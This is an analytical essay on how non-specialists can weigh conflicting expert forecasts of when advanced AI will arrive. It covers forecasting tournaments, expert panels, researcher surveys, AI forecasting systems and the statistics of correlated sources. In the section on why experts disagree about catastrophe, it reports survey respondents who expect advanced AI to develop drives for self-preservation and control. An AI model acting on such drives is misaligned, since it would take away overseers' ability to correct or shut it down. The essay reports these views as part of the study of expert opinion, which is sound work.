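A non-specialist could try Goldman's tests on five sources that disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. One is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Another is LeCun, who has been a university professor and Meta's chief AI scientist and thinks today's language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. The others are Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. The Metaculus date comes from the platform's own list of questions in July 2026, the panel's date comes from the institute's spring survey,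 and the rest come from Sarma and colleagues.

| Source | What would have to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI models as good as a Nobel laureate in several fields | One to two years from January 2026 |
| LeCun | Human-level AI, with no stated test | "Several years if not a decade" from October 2024, and perhaps much longer |
| Metaculus | A general AI system that meets the platform's fixed criteria | October 2032 |
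| AI Futures Project | AI that equals or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | About 2030, according to Daniel Kokotajlo in late 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | An affordable commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The different definitions explain part of the gap between these dates. Metaculus's date for "weakly general" AI was August 2028, four years earlier than its date for the harder question. But the AI Futures Project sets a higher standard than the panel, comparing AI with the best professionals rather than very good ones, and Kokotajlo's date is still 20 years earlier. The panel also requires a product that is on sale at a reasonable cost, and Kokotajlo may have had a looser idea of AGI in mind. Still, 20 years seems too long for the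 cost requirement to explain, so most of this disagreement is probably about timing rather than definitions.

A non-specialist cannot decide which AI experts to trust from their arguments alone. Amodei expects AI systems that are good at coding and research to help build better systems, which will then help build even better ones. LeCun replies, in effect, that systems that work by predicting the next word lack a model of the world and cannot plan, so improving them leads to a dead end. Both arguments make sense, but they depend on highly technical claims about what happens as models grow.

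Credentials don't settle which source to trust either. LeCun has the most distinguished scientific record, Amodei can see unreleased models, and many Metaculus users have practice at forecasting. Nobody has shown which of these matters most for predicting AGI. Agreement among the sources isn't much more help. Surveys, forecasting platforms and timeline models have all moved towards earlier dates in recent years, but the people behind them read one another, so these shifts may not be independent.

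Each side explains why the others are biased. People who expect AGI to arrive late point to commercial interests. Amodei's company needs investors, and Sarma and colleagues observe that the firms that invest most in AI often make the boldest claims about it, so their spending does not independently confirm their forecasts. But sceptics can have interests too, as LeCun does, because he has proposed his own alternative to language models and it will look better if language models fail.

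Another complaint is that surveys of AI researchers may skew toward early dates for AGI, because people who think AGI is near have more reason to work on AI. The same concern applies to Metaculus, whose users may be mostly technology enthusiasts. It applies even more to a small group such as the AI Futures Project, whose members presumably joined because they already took short timelines seriously.

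People who expect AGI early tend to answer that those who expect it later lack technical knowledge. Generalist forecasters may not understand the systems, and academics may not have seen the newest ones. Late forecasts may also reflect habit. Sarma and colleagues report some evidence, from a small set of predictions, that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The panel's forecast of 2050 was 24 years away, though that could easily be a coincidence. These possible biases are reasons to give a source less weight, but they don't prove a forecast wrong, and a listener will learn nothing from them if she applies them only to the side she already doubts.

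Track records are of little help so far, but one forecast can soon be checked. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that powerful AI systems would emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027". Outsiders should be able to judge that claim by the middle of 2027, provided that they can agree on what "powerful" means. LeCun's forecast is so loose that almost no outcome could prove it wrong. Other sceptics' claims have been easier to check. Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and benchmark scores have risen steeply since, though he could say that high scores are not the understanding he had in mind. In late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030, which is evidence against his earlier forecast but also a sign of his honesty. Metaculus has a good record on questions that have closed, but most of those were about the near future. The panel published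 its first results only in November 2025.

None of the five does well on every test. Amodei is the worst source for the date because he has the most to gain, but he is probably the best placed to know what unreleased models can do. Metaculus and the panel are better sources for the date, mainly because each combines many people's judgements and no single interest dominates. Their estimates still differ by about 18 years, so a listener who trusts both should be very unsure of the date.

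### Why AI experts disagree about catastrophe

Experts' claims about what other experts don't know can be partly tested, and Field tested one with a survey. It went to 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds of those who replied were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

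The answers formed two clusters, which Field labels AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". People who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that future AI would have no goals of its own and that people could always turn it off. The other group expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The two groups were less sharply divided than Yampolskiy and LeCun. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

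Many respondents did not know basic ideas in AI safety. A third had never heard of the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests, or had only heard the name. For scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than people, the figure was 58%. For instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different aims would all tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, it was 63%. Only 21% knew this last idea well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.)

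People who knew less were also less worried. Among those unfamiliar with scalable oversight, 41% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15% of those familiar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not having read the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, a novice should give less weight to a machine-learning expert who dismisses the risk, as she would to a software developer's views on cybersecurity.

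The evidence that sceptics doubt AI risks because they know less about safety is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Respondents could also know an idea without knowing its name. About half expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, though far fewer knew the term "instrumental convergence". More than 40% were also unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard concept in machine learning. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the rest, so sceptics could call their views uninformed too.

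Another of Field's results suggests a different explanation. Safety researchers agreed more strongly that existing methods can produce AGI, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. Someone who thinks current methods won't come close to AGI has a good reason to worry less about it, however much she has read. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, so their average could be fairly inaccurate, but the gap is large.

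Field also tried to change people's minds. Respondents read one of four short texts: an excerpt on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a magazine article that did not mention AGI. Average concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was not statistically significant, and the dramatic scenario had about the same effect as the magazine article. Field takes this as a sign that the two views are firmly held. However, the test could have missed fairly large effects. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per text if the groups were equal, and comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.85 standard deviations. Each text also took less than five minutes to read, and people who have worked on AI for years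 would need a very good reason to change their minds that quickly.

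## How accurate expert forecasts of AI have been

Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the best evidence a novice could have, but most forecasts about AI concern dates that haven't arrived. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. The best records so far come from a tournament held in 2022 and a panel that began in 2025, and both mostly test how well people forecast a few years ahead.

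### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in relevant fields, though accounts differ on which group had the 89. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether good forecasters of the near future had distinctive views about the distant future.

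By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of these questions concerned well-known tests of AI: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils in which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

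| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups clearly expected too little, but this is weaker evidence against them than four unrelated failures would be. The four outcomes were closely related, because they all depended on large language models improving quickly. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, on the superforecasters' figures, and about 1 in 500 on the experts'. If one rapid advance in language models was enough to bring about all four, the superforecasters in effect made one bad forecast, and the chance of all four happening could have been as high as their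 lowest figure, 2.3%. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will occasionally give an event a 2.3% chance and see it happen.

The four outcomes show that both groups underestimated how fast language models would improve at tests with definite answers, but not that the same people would underestimate AI's effect on jobs or make the same mistake again. Participants gave their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many have presumably changed their minds about language models since.

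The four outcomes are also limited evidence that experts forecast AI better than superforecasters do. They favour the experts' figures by about 65 to 1 if counted as independent, but by only about 4 to 1 if counted as a single event. Experts were also less accurate than superforecasters about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so their better forecasts on AI may be partly due to a general optimism about technology.

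Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

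Individual participants, however, did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have been a poor guide to the AI questions, where the scores rose steeply.

Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If individual accuracy follows a bell curve, that is like moving from the middle of the group to the 84th percentile. The evidence that the median beat the no-change rule was weak, and it did not beat extending the trend. A median helps because people's errors partly cancel, so it would have helped less on the AI questions, where both groups were wrong in the same direction.

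The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. Views on the long-run risk from AI differ widely. In a 2024 study by the institute, worried experts gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters gave it 0.12%. The tournament's results give neither side grounds to dismiss the other as bad forecasters. But with only 38 questions, many unrelated to AI, luck has a large effect on each person's score and could hide a modest link between accuracy and views on risk.

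More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, the institute has asked a standing panel new questions every month, and it plans to continue through 2028. At its launch the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists were professors, and 20 of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It weights the public's answers to match the US population, but most of these respondents had been especially engaged in earlier studies, so they may know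 more about AI than the average American.

Most of the panel's questions resolve according to a published figure, such as the best score on a benchmark. Where no suitable figure exists, the panel can decide the outcome. For example, the question about AGI resolves when more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists. This lets the institute reward good forecasts on subjects that no statistic covers, but forecasters have to predict what other panellists will believe as well as what AI will do.

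Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Someone who hears only one expert's range will therefore usually underestimate the uncertainty. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. But a quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave no more than about 30%.

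The experts' professions explain very little of this disagreement. The institute compared the different kinds of expert on each question, and 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 20 if the comparisons were independent. This is some evidence against the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI and that people who work for AI companies are unusually optimistic. The leaders of those companies do expect much faster progress than the panel, but the panel's industry members as a group do not stand out.

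The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked, about nine months apart, how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. Participants answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The institute reports that, among those who answered both times, the average expert's expected level rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than that. Answers about the most likely level changed more, with 53% of experts choosing the level of electricity, up from 38%.

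AI has already exceeded some of the panel's forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader of the results pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. Still, the question will resolve at 33% or higher, so the forecast for 2026 was far too low.

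The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon may prove too low as well. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours and the public's was 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

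These early results probably make the panel look more cautious than it is. A forecast that AI will reach a milestone in 2030 can be proved wrong in 2026 if AI reaches it early, but if AI is late, nobody will know until 2030. The first forecasts to fail will therefore mostly be those that expected too little progress. The forecasts that have failed so far are also about benchmarks, and the panel's forecasts about society could still prove too high. One example is the median expert's forecast that generative AI will assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030.

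### The "slow, moderate, rapid" question

The institute's first survey described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute announced that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

In November 2025, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the experts had not given those probabilities. The institute had asked them what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. An expected share of the vote is different from the probability of winning, since someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

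Two panellists can give the same forecast while holding very different beliefs. Suppose both expect 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress. One is sure the share will be 23% whatever happens. The other sees a 25% chance of astonishing progress, after which 80% would choose rapid, and a 75% chance of modest progress, after which only 4% would, so her expected share is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4% = 23%. She thinks there is a one in four chance that most of the panel will choose rapid progress, while he thinks there is no chance of that.

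One of the report's researchers at first defended presenting the results as probabilities, as long as the wording made clear that they referred to the best-matching scenario. He said the method draws on the panel's combined judgement and lets the institute reward accurate answers. By early December, the institute had reworded both the report and its announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Answers to the AGI question can be presented as probabilities, even though it also depends on a vote, because the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree.

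The same reader complained that the slow scenario was too ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. A panellist who expected much less had no scenario that fit, and seeing this one described as slow might have led her to raise her other forecasts. The researcher replied that she could still choose slow progress as the closest match, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached that level. This reply addresses the lack of a fitting scenario better than it addresses the possible effect on her other forecasts. It also shows that panellists disagreed about what AI could do in 2025, so two people with the same forecast may have been imagining different futures.

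### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project, has the longest series of expert forecasts. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Researchers answered the newest survey in December 2024, but the results weren't published until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the median forecast for when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the median was 2098.

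| Survey | 50% chance that AI can do all tasks | 50% chance that AI can do all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 | about 104 years |

The median forecast puts full automation of labour more than half a century after high-level machine intelligence, but the two dates ought to be much closer. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do the work of every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

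Both definitions are about what machines could do, not whether employers use them, so delays in adoption don't explain the gap, though Sarma and colleagues suggest in one passage that they do. Perhaps people who read "every task" think of short, separate exercises, while people who read "occupation" picture a surgeon or a teacher at work and notice everything the job involves. The researchers who run the survey say they don't know why the gap is so large.

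Different groups answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that individual researchers contradicted themselves. But because of the gap, a news report could truthfully give either the 2040s or the 2090s as the time when AI researchers expect machines to match people. Averaging the two dates wouldn't help, since there is no reason to think their errors are equal and opposite.

Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone has a given chance of being reached, and others for the chance of reaching it by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such changes can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Estimates of very small risks can shift far more. In one Forecasting Research Institute study, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people were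 asked for a percentage. The median was 1 in 15 million when they were asked for a "1 in X" chance and given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

The change between editions may be more informative than any single date, because AI Impacts keeps most of its questions the same. In 2016, the median date for all tasks was 2061, or 45 years away. By the end of 2024, it was 18 years away. The date for all occupations has also moved much closer since 2022. This suggests the earlier forecasts were too late, at least by the respondents' present standards. A good forecaster should not be able to predict which way she will change her mind, because if she expects to move to an earlier date, she should move there now. Three revisions in the same direction could still be chance, especially since ChatGPT's release between the 2022 and 2023 surveys may account for the largest of them.

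Critics often point to these surveys' low response rates. For the newest one, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to researchers who had published in one of six leading venues in 2023. It got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and used 1,580 of them. People who care about the subject may be more likely to reply. AI Impacts checked for this in the 2023 survey and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, but that check can't rule out that those who replied held different opinions from those in the same group who didn't. According to Portfolio, the newest survey also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research in those venues. The survey's answers were about 21 months old when they came out, a long time in a field where a panel's forecast can be out of date within weeks.

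### Forecasts that expected too much

Forecasts of AI progress have sometimes been too fast as well as too slow. In December 2024, Elon Musk wrote that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Hardly anyone now claims that it did, though "increasingly likely" does not necessarily mean he gave it a high probability. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, was also far too early when he predicted in 2016 that AI would soon make it pointless to train radiologists.

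*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is easier to grade because it gives approximate dates for specific events. In early 2026, the project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It estimated that quantities such as benchmark scores had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, although most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would occur in mid-2029, about 51 months after publication instead of 33.

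That is a good result for such a bold forecast. AI progressed more slowly than the scenario predicted, but three years earlier the tournament's participants had underestimated progress by much more. However, the project graded its own work and had to choose how to combine very different predictions into one figure. The predictions for 2025 were also the easiest to get right. The scenario's most important claim is that AI will take over AI research and then improve very rapidly, and progress in 2025 provides little evidence about whether that will happen.

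The project's dates have moved in both directions. Its leader, Kokotajlo, pushed his date back to about 2030, but in November 2026 the project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites. Someone who had relied on the project throughout would have changed her plans twice in about a year. New evidence may have justified both revisions, but they suggest that the project's dates are less certain than a single year implies.

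Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, analyses a survey in which people forecast AI's progress over 2025. It notes that many papers describe AI progress as fast, but few people say exactly how fast or whether anyone predicted it. One-year surveys help answer these questions and give forecasters results soon enough to learn from, though only about developments that show up within a year.

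### AI systems as forecasters

Language models can also make forecasts, and they can answer thousands of questions in the time a panel takes to answer a few. Testing them fairly on past events is difficult because the outcome may be in a model's training data or turn up in its web searches. The best tests therefore use questions about future events.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the strongest systems, built at a research laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model research each question separately, choosing their own searches as they go, and each gives a probability. Another copy, the supervisor, looks for points on which they disagree and runs more searches to settle them. Finally, the system moves the combined probability further from 50%, because language models tend to hedge, for example by giving 60% to an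 event that has an 85% chance.

When the team asked a supervisor model only to read all the forecasts and decide on a final figure, the model gave too much weight to unusual opinions and did worse than a plain average. It did better when it checked the facts behind the disagreements.

Alur and colleagues report that their system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the test that Karger and colleagues introduced. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, it was slightly less accurate than the market. But combining the two sets of forecasts was more accurate than using the market's alone, so the system must have added information that the traders had missed or underused.

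Metaculus is not convinced that any AI system has matched superforecasters. Alur and colleagues compared their system with superforecasters on questions whose outcomes were already known. They searched for leaked answers and found few, but Metaculus thinks such tests are inconclusive. The team also ran a live test, but it covered only 64 questions and compared the system with the market, not with superforecasters.

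In four live quarterly tournaments that Metaculus ran between mid-2024 and mid-2025, a team of its best human forecasters scored higher than a team of the best AI systems every time. In three of the four, the difference was too large to be likely by chance. The gap did not shrink over that year. In May 2026 the top human forecasters were still ahead of every individual system, although the systems had come close to matching the combined forecast of Metaculus's ordinary users.

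Rankings in open competitions can make AI systems look better than this. In Metaculus's spring 2026 cup, one system finished 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. However, many entrants answered only a few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, it also ranked 33rd, slightly below the middle.

ForecastBench's results from October 2025 were similar. The best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The typical member of the public ranked 22nd, below many language models, after ranking just behind the superforecasters a year earlier. A good AI system may therefore already forecast better than most people, at least on the kinds of question in these tests.

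If the trends continue in a straight line, the best AI systems will match superforecasters on ForecastBench around November 2026 (95% range: December 2025 to January 2028) and overtake Metaculus's best forecasters around June 2027. Both dates are rough, partly because human forecasters are improving too. In an experiment with 991 participants, those who could consult an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, forecast 24% to 28% more accurately.

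It isn't clear that AI systems that do well on these tests would also be good at forecasting AI. Alur and colleagues note that ForecastBench includes questions about the ratings of professional chess players, and that Metaculus's tests include some about podcast rankings. These questions resolve quickly and have plenty of past data, unlike questions about when AGI will arrive. The tournament's results suggest that even for people, accuracy on short-run questions may be a weak predictor of accuracy on long-run ones.

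Language models give similar answers about the long-run risk from AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than AI researchers gave. The researchers' median in AI Impacts' newest survey was also 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The models probably learned from much of the same text, including reports of what researchers believe, so their agreement adds very little to the evidence from the researchers.

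## What happens when sources repeat one another

Agreement between people can be as uninformative as agreement between language models that learned from the same text. A newcomer who asks ten acquaintances when AGI will arrive, and hears "around 2035" from all of them, may assume that all ten have looked into it, even if only one has and the other nine are repeating that person's date.

Goldman explained what such followers add. Their agreement is evidence for a leader's claim only if they would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. The strength of that evidence is the ratio

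P(follower agrees | leader is right) / P(follower agrees | leader is wrong)

Suppose a leader is right 80% of the time, so the odds that a given claim is right are 4 to 1. A follower who repeats everything the leader says will agree whether the leader is right or wrong, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many such followers there are. Now suppose a follower checks the leader's work and accepts 90% of the right claims but only 45% of the wrong ones. This follower is twice as likely to accept a right claim as a wrong one, so their agreement raises the odds to 8 to 1, or about 89%. A follower can therefore add evidence without being fully independent, but only if they can catch some of the leader's mistakes.

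Even people who simply follow a leader provide some evidence, because they may have had good reasons to choose that leader. But this is evidence about the leader's competence, so a listener who already trusts the leader for the same reasons would be counting it twice.

A copied belief can still be correct. In the comments on Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), a reader recalls that in 2018 more than a dozen people said AI would soon reach a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. The reader pressed a couple of people further and traced the belief to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. About a year later, Hassabis turned out to be right, but the others' agreement had added little or no evidence beyond his own opinion.

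### How many sources a crowd is worth

Most sources are neither pure copies nor fully independent. If n forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r, then

effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r, the average of n forecasts is as accurate as the average of m independent ones, where m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r). If each forecaster's typical error is s, the average of the n forecasts has an expected squared error of s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent forecasters, it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

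When r is positive, we can split each forecaster's error into a part that everyone shares and a part of her own. The shared part might come from a paper they have all read. The correlation r is the fraction of the squared error that comes from the shared part. Averaging the forecasts cancels out the individual parts but leaves the shared part unchanged.

With 20 forecasters and an r of 0.5, the effective number is 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more forecasters hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

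| Number of forecasters | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 6.90 | 1.90 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

Suppose each of the 20 forecasters has a typical error of 20 years. If their errors were independent, their average would have a typical error of about 4.5 years. If the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.5, the average has a typical error of about 14.5 years, so a listener who assumes independence will underestimate the error by a factor of more than three.

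Forecasters who share most of their errors also give similar dates, and listeners take that agreement as a sign of accuracy. With an r of 0.9, the 20 forecasts would typically differ from their average by only about 6 years, even though each would typically be off by 20 years.

A less accurate source can be more useful than another good one if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the sources already consulted. Averaging two forecasters who each have a typical error of 20 years, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, gives a typical error of 17.3 years. Replacing one of them with an outsider whose typical error is 25 years, but whose errors are uncorrelated with the other forecaster's, lowers the typical error of the average to 16 years.

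Nobody can yet calculate r for AGI forecasts, because their errors are still unknown. The 2022 tournament suggests r is well above zero for AI, since superforecasters and experts both underestimated language models. The formula also assumes every pair of forecasters is equally correlated, but real forecasters come in clusters. The formula is best used as a warning about large numbers of similar sources, and any exact figure it gave for AGI would be a guess.

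### Information cascades

Even people who reason well and have their own evidence can begin to copy one another. Two papers from 1992 showed how: *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, by Abhijit Banerjee, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In an information cascade, the choices already made outweigh each newcomer's own evidence, so every newcomer makes the same choice and the group never learns what evidence they had.

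Suppose people take turns predicting whether AI will pass a certain test by 2030. Yes and no are equally likely at the start. Each person has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, such as the result of a small experiment. Everyone hears the earlier answers but not the signals behind them, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Ann goes first and follows her signal, so Ben can infer it from her answer. If his own signal matches hers, he gives the same answer. If it doesn't, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin. Cara goes third. If Ann and Ben gave different answers, she knows that their signals conflicted, so she ignores both and follows her own. But if both said yes, she knows that Ann's signal was yes and that Ben's probably was too. Together their answers make the odds about 3 to 1 in favour of yes. A signal of no would favour no by only 7 to 3,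 so Cara says yes whatever her signal is. The fourth person knows this, so they learn nothing from Cara's answer and also say yes whatever their signal is. Everyone after that does the same.

If the right answer is no, the chance that Ann and Ben both say yes is 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%. The 0.65 is the 30% chance that Ben's signal is wrong plus half of the 70% chance that it is right, because he tosses a coin when his signal contradicts Ann's answer. The chance that both correctly say no is 0.7 × 0.85, or 59.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, and the next two people start over. The group therefore ends up in the wrong cascade with probability 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%.

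That is hardly better than asking Ann alone, who is wrong 30% of the time. If 21 people instead revealed their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong only 2.6% of the time. With 101 people, the chance of error would be less than 1 in 10,000. An outsider who hears the first ten people say yes and treats their answers as ten independent signals will put the odds that yes is right at nearly 4,800 to 1, when they are about 3 to 1.

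A cascade is easy to overturn because it rests on so little evidence. If someone is known to have run two experiments that both pointed to no, the odds against are 5.4 to 1, enough to outweigh the whole line of people saying yes. When the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran a game of this kind in a laboratory, cascades formed regularly, and some were wrong.

Real debates about AI differ from the model in ways that mostly help prevent cascades. People give reasons as well as conclusions, so Ben could say that his experiment contradicted Ann's and that he had tossed a coin. They can also give probabilities. If Ann said 70%, Ben would say 84% if his signal matched hers and 50% if it didn't, so Cara could work out both signals and no cascade would start. People can also change their minds when new evidence arrives. Even the habit of giving advice too little weight helps, because someone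 who follows her own signal reveals it to everyone else.

But people can copy reasons as easily as conclusions. A listener who hears the same argument from ten people has heard only one argument, though it may seem more convincing each time. The model also leaves out the wish to fit in, which can lead people to keep their doubts to themselves.

### The four-month doubling time

In 2026, three organisations besides METR published a figure of about four months for the time it takes AI's time horizon to double, but all three figures come from METR's data. They appeared in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Because they share a source, their agreement is weaker confirmation than readers might expect from a government body, a small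 forecasting group and an AI company with different interests.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives several doubling times for the 50% horizon, and they depend heavily on the starting date. The table shows how much the horizon would grow in a year at each rate.

| Source | Doubling time | Data | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 196 days | METR's tasks, since 2019 | 3.6-fold |
| METR | 131 days | METR's tasks, since 2023 | 7-fold |
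| METR | 89 days | METR's tasks, since 2024 | 17-fold |
| AISI | 4.2 months | METR's 80% horizons, since late 2024 | 7-fold |
| AI Futures Project | 4 and 4.5 months | Two forecasters' judgements, mainly from METR's data | 8-fold and 6-fold |
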